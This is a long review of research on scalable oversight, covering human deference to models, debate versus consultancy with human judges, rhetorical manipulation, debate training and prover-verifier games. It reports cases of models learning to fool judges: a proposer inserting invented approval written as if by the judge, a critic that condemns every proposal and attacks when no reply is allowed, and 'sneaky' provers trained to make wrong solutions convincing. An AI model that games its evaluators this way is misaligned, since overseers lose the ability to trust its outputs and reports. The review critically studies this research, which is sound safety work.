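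The MMLU evidence is only a correlation. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the transcripts don't show that asking the model more questions made anyone less accurate. The tests also treated all 399 conversations as independent, though some of the pattern could come from participants who knew less and had longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference "may explain some" of the gains, which seems right. Bowman's result doesn't show whether people detected the model's errors.

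### Two attempts to do better than the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have known which was right.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which the researchers call a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model (p = 0.003). Those who also saw the debates were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model (p = 0.37). These tests don't show that the debates helped, because they compare each group with the model rather than with the other group. The difference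 between the two groups was 4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 10 even if all the answers were independent.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They estimated by simulation that 106 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four right answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points. They recruited that many freelancers in the UK, who worked through the 48 questions over several weeks.

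For each question, participants first said how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and estimated again. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

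Participants who received the research questions got 73% right, and the others got 74% (p = 0.19). The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the published spreads, is about −3 to +1 points. This rules out the 8-point improvement that the study was designed to detect, at least for these 48 questions, so the null result is much more informative than one from a small study. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

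In a secondary analysis, the p-value depended heavily on how the researchers treated repeated answers from the same person. They converted each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and measured how far participants moved towards the right answer. Those with the research questions moved about 0.17 less. When the researchers averaged each person's changes and compared the two groups, the p-value was 0.09. A more elaborate model estimated almost the same effect, 0.16, but with a p-value of 0.010. The first p-value is more credible because the model allowed participants to differ in their overall confidence but not in how much they changed their minds, so it treated the 48 changes from one person as separate evidence about the research questions. The apparent harm was also present only among the 67 people in the first of two recruitment waves, not the 39 in the second.

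### Confirmation bias

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

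Some of this could be reasonable inference from misleading evidence. GPT-4 probably got certain questions wrong because the easily available information points to the wrong answer, and an unbiased person researching the same questions might be misled too. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone saw the model's answer before starting their research. A third group that researched the questions before seeing the answer would help. GPT-4 was also wrong on only 12 of the study's questions, so a different dozen might give a different result.

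Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study is therefore a fair test of this kind of help from GPT-4 but provides little evidence about better guidance. Neither experiment tested multi-round debate. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), including Recchia, study free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

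### Contested claims about COVID-19

Judges who already have strong opinions are a harder test for debate than readers of unfamiliar stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources for three rounds, either on both sides of a debate or as a consultant randomly assigned to the true or false side. The judges could ask questions in both formats.

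Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, across 448 consultancies. At the end, debate led consultancy by 15 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and by 5 among sceptics. The lead among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2), but this doesn't show that debate works less well for them. A direct test of whether the effect differed between the two groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

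The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so they provide less evidence than 896 independent sessions would. If verdicts from the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, for instance, the 95% interval for the overall lead would widen from 4–16 points to about 2–18, which still excludes zero.

The choice of baseline matters more. The published counts imply that judges were right in 84% of consultancies in which the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those in which it didn't. With debate, they were right 70% of the time. If those rates stayed the same, judges would do as well with a consultant that defended the truth 70% of the time as they did with debate, and better with one that defended it more often. Judges might also trust a usually honest consultant more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which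 an oversight method with human judges beat a leading model that chose its own side.

### Unfamiliar science, one verdict per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids repeated verdicts from the same person by giving each of its 507 participants only one debate or consultancy. Participants chose between two statements about a technology, such as nuclear fusion or 3D-printed organs, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

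Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in consultancy, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The paper concludes that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not.

The debate group started 10 points lower, however, so it had more mistakes to correct. Consultancy judges also earned less, averaging about £11 an hour compared with £17, which might have affected how carefully they worked. Some other participants read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before joining a group discussion. Across all 324 people who read a debate and then judged the same statements again, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about 10 points is smaller than the 16 in the headline result, but it comes from more than three times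 as many people, and its 95% interval of about 5 to 16 points is entirely above zero.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here than in the two earlier studies. The table compares final accuracy. Its intervals are calculated as if verdicts were independent, so the first two intervals are probably too narrow.

| Study | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
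| Michael and colleagues | 19 | 84% | 74% | 10 (0 to 21) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 70% | 60% | 10 (4 to 16) |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* | 172 | 58% | 49% | 9 (−6 to 24) |

The similar leads across stories, medical claims and technology are encouraging, but the intervals are wide, so some of the agreement is luck. All three studies used random consultancy as the baseline, so none shows that people would gain 10 points over asking a model that usually tells the truth.

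The power analysis in the 2026 study called for 200 participants across five conditions to test whether the effect of each format depended on prior beliefs. But a study would need about 390 people in the debate condition and another 390 in the consultancy condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between them.

### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

Even if debate helps on average, a model trained to win might learn to exploit judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people recruited through Prolific. Six language models helped to screen the debates, but the main results use only human verdicts, one from each person.

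Models debated who had committed the crime in one of four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: stressing an early piece of information, arguing at greater length, using technical jargon or committing logical fallacies. Each style was used by the culprit's accuser in some debates and by the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so the experiment could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

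The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant alone. This is good evidence that presentation can influence human judges even when an opponent can reply. The size of the effect may not carry over to other debates, because the screening may have selected unusually effective manipulations. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed at least one screening model's verdict in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so some of their influence may have been rational.

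Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But each story was used with only one order, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke second may have been harder. Swapping the order within each story would show which explanation is right. Because the design was balanced, overall accuracy must have been close to 52%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy was this low even though the judges, like those in Michael and colleagues' study, had no access to the stories, so hiding the text is not enough to make debate work on every task.

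Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used a manipulation. These participants chose that side less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). Recognising a manipulation may help people resist it. However, Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

### The average judge

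The judges in these studies were university debaters, freelancers and online workers, so the average results apply to people like them. If a developer employed doctors to judge medical answers, the benefit of debate and the tendency to defer could each be different.

Taking one verdict from each person gives a clean estimate of average accuracy but can't show how much judges differ. An average of 58% could come from judges who each have a 58% chance of being right, or from a mixture of good judges and people who guess. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered the same 48 questions, which gives more information about these differences. The standard deviation of accuracy between participants was only 4 to 6 percentage points, about what chance would produce if everyone were equally good. In the model of participants' confidence, questions varied about three times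 as much as people did. For a study like this one, adding questions would probably do more than adding judges to show whether the result generalises.

One possible reason for the similarity is that participants relied on the same model. If so, a larger panel would do little to correct the model's mistakes, because averaging reduces errors that judges make separately but not those they share. In the 2026 study of unfamiliar science, majority votes by groups of three were right 62.5% of the time. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach about 63%, so this result shows no sign of shared errors. But the study formed only 72 such groups, and its judges had heard both sides.

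## Models trained to debate

Few teams have trained language models to debate, and none of the four main experiments below reports two debate runs that differ only in random seed.

### Two early experiments

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained Claude 2 to argue both sides of reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Each side wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and a judge that could not read the story chose between two answers. The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred their answer, while the judge trained on the correct answers. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

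Most of that gain probably came from training the judge, because Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. The update describes no repeated runs. If the tests before and after training were independent, the 4.6-point gain would be about 1.7 standard errors. Both tests used the same questions, so the number of standard errors is probably somewhat higher.

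Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed, so any gain had to come from the arguments. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts. They used a form of direct preference optimisation, in which the model compared pairs of its own speeches for the same side and learned to favour the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated earlier debates (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

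That p-value is too small to come from one verdict on each of the 433 test questions. A 4-point gain means about 17 more correct verdicts. Even if training had corrected 17 verdicts and made none wrong, a sign test would give p = 0.000015. The calculation probably counted several debates or checkpoints per question as separate evidence.

Arnesen and colleagues report no second seed for their main experiment. They partially replicated it by training separate models for one-turn debates, where the judge's accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill. Across training checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with random consultancy. It was right 75% of the time when it read consultants' speeches for both answers side by side, so seeing both sides explains most of debate's 9-point lead over random consultancy.

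The team changed the learning rate for the second round of debate training, after a similar search found no benefit for consultancy. The paper describes the new rate as lower but prints it as 5⁻⁵, which is higher than the 10⁻⁵ it replaced. Anyone repeating the work would have to check the public code for the correct value.

### Better proposals and worse verdicts

In both of these experiments, each debater had to defend an assigned answer. In 2026, a team at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, let the proposer choose its own answer. The team wanted to know whether training against a judge without access to the correct answers would make the proposals more accurate.

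The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They debated the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. At each training step, the model debated each of 64 problems eight times. The update compared each proposal's reward with the average for the eight proposals on that problem, and did the same for the critiques. The team tested each of four protocols with one seed.

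| Protocol | Source of the reward | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | The known answer | Upper limit |
| Consultancy | A judge who reads only the proposal | Lower limit |
| Two-turn debate | A judge who reads the proposal and a critique | In between |
| Four-turn debate | A judge who also reads a rebuttal and a final critique | In between |

Consultancy here is the open kind, so it amounts to ordinary training against a judge.

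Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose under all four protocols. With the Llama judge, both debate runs scored between consultancy and RLVR, as the team had expected. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the curves were no longer clearly separate. This judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could add little.

However, in the four-turn debate with the Llama judge, verdict agreement dropped sharply after about 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language whether or not it contained a mistake. It also learned to agree with the proposal at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

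Proposals can improve while verdicts deteriorate because the update depends only on which proposals do better than others on the same problem. In an invented example, half the proposals are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 85% of the time. Later, the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of the right proposals and 1% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are now correct only about 55% of the time, but training still favours right proposals because they earn more on average than wrong ones. The training signal is much weaker, however. If four of the eight proposals are right, there is a 63% chance that the judge rejects all eight, which leaves no difference in reward for the update to use.

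The ranking of the protocols is weak evidence. Few people would doubt that RLVR should come first, and even if debate made no difference, consultancy would come last among the other three runs a third of the time. The MATS team acknowledges that it was partly aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than the consultancy ones. It had not tested a control with an untrained critic, and it would not claim that any method was better than another. The judge's decline is more convincing, because it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic caused it.

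### Seven runs and an upper reference

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a larger experiment with a more favourable result. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training against a model that acts as the judge.

The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on AIME-style competition maths problems, holding back half of them for validation. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In the main debate format, the model proposed a solution and then, with a different prompt, criticised it. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

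| Training | Runs | Difference between runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (baseline) | 3 | Seed | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | Critiques of up to 50, 100 or 150 words; one run with another critic prompt | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | None | 77.3% |

Debate beats the baseline by 2.1 points, which is 45% of the gap between the baseline and RLVR. The team estimates a 0.9987 probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy.

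### How secure is the 2.1-point lead?

To get these figures, the team used a moving window of three training steps to find the best stretch of each run. It then pooled the validation answers from these windows across all runs in a group, as if a single model had produced them. Finally, it treated each answer as an independent trial and calculated the probability that one group had the higher true accuracy.

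The team warns that this makes the 0.9987 too high. A model's repeated answers to one question are not independent. The published bounds imply about 9,600 pooled answers for the baseline and 6,600 for debate, and a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the difference. If each question had eight answers with a correlation of 0.4, the standard error would almost double and the probability would fall to about 94%. If both methods faced the same questions, comparing them question by question could recover some of the lost precision.

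Pooling also hides the variation between the seven training runs. Let s be the run-to-run standard deviation of peak accuracy, and assume it is the same for both methods. The standard error of the difference is then

> s × √(1/3 + 1/4) = 0.76s

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors, or 1.96s, in each direction. It excludes zero only if s is below 2.11/1.96, or about 1.1 points. The table shows the interval for several spreads from the language-model studies discussed earlier.

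| Run-to-run standard deviation | Where a similar spread occurred | 95% interval for debate's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Programming, 32B model | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| 1.0 points | Programming, 7B model | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| 2.4 points | Self-training, AIME problems | −2.6 to 6.8 |
| 5 points | Verma's estimate | −7.7 to 11.9 |

The DeepMind team found the spread among its debate runs comparable to the spread among the baseline seeds, but its statistical appendix gives no figure for either. Either spread is unlikely to be far below 1 point. Each baseline run contributed about 3,200 answers and each debate run about 1,600, so sampling alone would give the measured peaks of identical models a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the baseline and 1.1 for debate. The spread would be smaller if all the runs answered the same questions. Otherwise, small real differences between the trained models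 would be enough to make the interval include zero.

A test based only on the order of the seven scores could not reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because even if every debate run beat every baseline run, the two-sided p-value would be 2/35, or about 0.057.

Choosing each run's best window biases its accuracy upward, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The bias grows with the number of windows near the top and the noise in each score. Both are probably greater for debate, since its accuracy stayed near the peak for much of the run and its windows contained fewer answers. For example, picking the best of 20 equally good windows would overstate debate's accuracy by about 2.0 points, while picking the best of five would overstate the baseline's by 0.9. The difference would account for half of the reported lead. The team could check this by choosing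 the window on half of the validation questions and measuring accuracy on the other half.

The four debate runs also vary in setup, using three word limits and two prompts between them. Averaging over these settings makes the result slightly more general than four seeds of a single version would. But with one run per setting, nobody can separate the effect of a setting from the effect of its seed.

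The 45% is even less certain because it depends on a single RLVR run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had scored one point higher, and 57% if it had scored one point lower. If debate's own score had been one point lower or higher, the figure would have been 24% or 67%, respectively.

The team expected RLVR to vary less between runs because the program that scores solutions is not random. That removes one source of variation, but the sampled solutions still differ. In the studies discussed earlier that used automatically checked rewards, the standard deviation between runs ranged from under 1 point to 30 points.

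Debate probably reached a slightly higher peak in these runs. It is much less clear whether it would lead by 2 points, or at all, in another set of runs.

### The judge's decline without a critic

The baseline's behaviour after its peak is a larger and more convincing result. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

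> (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. In the invented table in the first section, the coefficient falls from 0.75 before training to 0.41 afterwards. It can fall without hacking if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the drop in the baseline's accuracy is important additional evidence.

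The transcripts leave little doubt that hacking occurred. The proposer learned to insert comments approving its own solution, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary takes letters from the top of a pile, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter would always be typed first after lunch. It added several lines of invented approval, and the judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed the ninth letter already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon.

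An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain this decline. In a summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers report that a single model learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. These covered at least nine runs, including three baseline seeds, a weaker judge, prompts asking for wrong answers, a fifth of the training problems, solutions in numbered steps, and a format in which the judge compared two solutions. Hacking began sooner with fewer training problems. The researchers suggest that tricks for fooling a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

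With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth remained stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This could matter more to a developer than a higher peak, because finding the peak requires known answers, and a developer with enough of them could train on them directly. A developer without them would probably train past the peak, so accuracy late in training is the more useful comparison. The paper shows late accuracy in graphs, but its main table reports only peaks.

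The DeepMind team also tested whether the proposer and critic were cycling through strategies instead of improving. In one debate run, it paired each version of the proposer with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which neither showed consistent gains against recent opponents. If they were cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, newer versions would keep beating slightly older opponents, so this is reasonable evidence against cycling in that run. The team did not pair debaters from different runs, which would have shown whether separately trained critics find the same weaknesses.

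### Slower learning as a rival explanation

The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, because training two roles together was otherwise unstable. The paper reports no baseline trained at the lower rate. Only half of each batch in the debate runs trained the proposer's solutions.

Hacking could therefore have appeared later under debate partly because the lower learning rate slowed all of the model's learning. The baseline reached a 90% impersonation rate 30% of the way through training. If progress were proportional to the learning rate, a model trained at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate would not reach that level until 120% of the way through, after the experiment had ended. A lower learning rate can also produce a better final model, so it might account for part of the difference in peak accuracy.

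Slower training alone doesn't explain the results very well. Under debate, accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and then stayed level, whereas a slowed-down baseline should peak and then start to fall, so the critic probably helped. But a slow decline could look level for a while, and progress isn't really proportional to the learning rate, so the available curves can't show how much of the stability came from the critic.

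The comparison with a weakened judge doesn't settle this either. The team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Verdicts then held up best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. This ordering fits the theory behind debate, but adding a rebuttal also reduced the share of training spent on the original solution from half to a third, so the more stable formats were again the slower ones.

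The experiment lacks a control baseline with a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size, ideally trained for four times as many steps. A check that takes less compute would plot accuracy in the existing runs against KL divergence from the starting model instead of the number of steps. If debate gave more accurate proposals at the same KL divergence, the learning rate would be a less likely explanation.

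### Word limits and the balance of the game

The favourable result also depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. According to the team's summary, accuracy collapsed. When the critic nearly always wins, the proposer's rewards are all close to zero and barely distinguish better solutions from worse ones.

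The team therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized it more the further it went over. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits worked, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Training with this judge presumably fails at some limit above 150 words, and a weaker judge might need a stricter limit. A limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

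The four successful runs show that debate training can work repeatedly once a team has found suitable settings, but not how often a new team would succeed, because they exclude the preliminary runs that led to the word limit. The team also mentions unsuccessful early versions that allowed draws or used an untrained critic. A developer without known answers would still have some warning of the failure that led to the word limit, since the critic's win rate is visible in the rewards. A critic that misled the judge on only some problems would be harder to notice.

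Changing the prompt did not remove the need to balance the rewards. One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to present the best case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and both prompts led to the same nitpicking. Even when the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong answer, training raised its accuracy to a peak similar to that of the ordinary runs. The MATS team's extra work on its debate prompts may therefore matter less late in training than it would in an experiment with fixed models, but this is only a guess because the two teams used different models and judges.

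Honest critics may also have trouble persuading the judge. In one test, the DeepMind team held the proposer's solutions fixed and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to that verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. If so, a more capable critic would be of limited use without a better judge.

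Training can also fail because the players hardly change. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a related game, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. The smallest prover barely moved from its starting policy, and the larger models showed no clear improvement. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what the models could learn, but acknowledge that the models were small and compute was limited. Because the players learned so little, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how the incentives would affect capable players.

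### Why the two 2026 experiments disagree

The MATS team found that debate training made judge hacking worse, while the DeepMind team found that it reduced hacking. The DeepMind team's early runs without a word limit failed in much the same way as the MATS runs, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Speaking order alone can't explain the disagreement, because the critic had the last word in both main experiments, but several other differences between them could.

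| | MATS team | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| Longest critique | 768 tokens, roughly 570 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Not shortened |
| Problems | MATH, mostly solved at the start | Harder problems, about a third unsolved at the start |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, average of eight votes |
| Debate runs | One seed for each format and judge | Four, with different settings |

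The DeepMind team emphasises problem difficulty. If 90% of proposals are right, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most about one debate in ten, so it can gain a lot by learning to attack correct work. If a third are wrong, it can win more debates by finding real mistakes. This incentive is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the DeepMind critic also dominated on the harder problems when its critiques could be long, so the word limit is the strongest candidate explanation.

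The judge may matter too. Flash Lite reasoned through the solution before voting, and its prompt warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct work. The MATS team did little to improve the prompt for its Llama judge. Another difference the DeepMind team lists is that it trained all the model's weights. The MATS result could also be partly due to an unusual seed, though this is less likely because the pattern was similar with a second judge.

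One experiment could distinguish between the main explanations. A team would train the same Qwen debaters with short or long critiques, on MATH or harder problems, and with the Llama judge or a stronger one. Each of the eight combinations would need several seeds. The team would keep the learning rate and the length of private reasoning constant, and record how often the judge rejected correct proposals and accepted wrong ones.

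If short critiques protected the judge in every combination, the word limit would explain most of the disagreement. If they helped only on harder problems, the DeepMind team's explanation would gain support. The factors could also interact in other ways, for example if a strong judge could cope with long critiques on hard problems but not on easy ones, where most of the critic's objections are false. With three seeds per combination, the experiment would take 24 runs, or about $6,000 at the MATS team's estimate of $250 per run, though harder problems would probably need longer answers and so cost more.

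The results would be more useful with two controls, one that trains against the judge alone at the same learning rate and one that trains the proposer against a critic that does not learn. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic when it used best-of-n selection to imitate training, but the DeepMind team's preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than its baseline. If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one in real training, a developer could keep the benefit of criticism without letting the critic learn to fool the judge.

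## Prover-verifier training

Unlike most debate training, prover-verifier training updates the checker as well as the prover, so the checker can learn to reject arguments that fooled it before. The experiments below all used known answers during training. They were meant to make solutions easier to check, in the hope that this would carry over to questions without known answers.

### Who has to move first

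*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is no. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

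The team analyzed how the order in which the players choose their strategies affects the outcome. If the verifier commits first and sees the problem only afterwards, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information. For example, suppose half the answers are yes. Informative messages would let the verifier confidently reject every false claim, which the prover's loss function penalizes without limit, while empty messages keep the verifier's estimate at 50%. If both choose at once, a complete and sound verifier is possible at equilibrium, but so is one that ignores the prover.

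*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) later showed that the result for verifier-first games can fail without restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies.

In practice, the two networks learn together, which is closer to the simultaneous game. Anil and colleagues proved that training reaches the good outcome in a very simple version of the game, from any starting point where the prover gives every permitted message some probability. The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so relative learning speeds may matter more than the starting point.

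Their larger experiment used 10-by-10 images containing a small plus sign. The verifier could examine only part of the image and had to decide the sign's colour, with the prover suggesting where to look. After training, the team froze the verifier and optimised messages to fool it. It still rejected 99% of false claims, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (The results table labels these figures "precision", but zero precision is impossible alongside the perfect recall it reports, so they are probably rejection rates.)

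The 99% comes from the best of four seeds, at the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. If training worked only half the time, at least one of four runs would still succeed 94% of the time. In the simpler experiment, the team kept training until the verifier's scores were perfect. These results show that the game can produce a robust verifier, but not how often it does.

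### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models solving grade-school maths problems. Both players came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The paper doesn't give their exact sizes, but in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The team split the training problems into two halves, one for each player, and repeated the following round:

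1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights. A prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky, and it writes several solutions to each problem.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for convincing incorrect ones.
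4. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the next verifier's training data.

A solution that scores at or below the average for its problem and role receives a reward of −1. A higher-scoring solution receives the difference between its score and the average, made negative if its correctness doesn't match its role. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

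| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover can therefore lose more for an unconvincing correct solution than for a convincing wrong one. The team also tried the more obvious rule, which gives a fixed penalty when a solution's correctness doesn't match the prover's role and otherwise uses the verifier's score as the reward. This rule worked less well, and helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a tiny model could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier could therefore probably succeed by recognising style without checking the maths.

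With the first rule, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier.

### Could people check the solutions?

The team asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the original model, a model trained only for correct answers, and the helpful provers. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

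OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training only for correctness eventually produced long, almost unintelligible solutions, and that people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking these as checking less optimised ones. With the helpful provers, people's accuracy in checking solutions rose over the rounds and ended level with their accuracy on the original model's solutions. The early rounds must therefore have made solutions harder to check, and the later rounds reversed this.

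If the judgements were spread evenly over eight versions of the model, each version's accuracy would have a standard error of only about 1 point, or somewhat more after allowing for repeated judgements from the same person. But that error doesn't account for variation between training sequences, and a prover from another sequence might write quite differently. The mix of problems may also have changed between rounds, because the team excluded problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third in each round.

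The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline in their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this flaw.

### Why five rounds are not five repetitions

Kirchner and colleagues do not report how many independent training runs they did, or any seeds. Their main training curves show one prover-verifier pair, and their tests of the verifier cover five rounds.

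| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later verifiers are harder to fool | Trend over rounds, tested with several verifier sizes and three kinds of attack |
| Helpful provers become more accurate | Trend over rounds, with similar behaviour at several verifier sizes and with a prover not fine-tuned on maths |
| People judge helpful solutions more accurately | Trend over rounds in one sequence |
| People find sneaky solutions harder to judge | Trend over rounds in the flawed pilot |

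Both models restart from their original weights each round, but each verifier learns from the earlier provers' solutions, so the rounds are not separate experiments. If the sneaky prover happens to find an unusual trick in the first round, every later verifier trains on it and every later prover has to find something else. All the rounds also share the same starting models, split of problems and settings.

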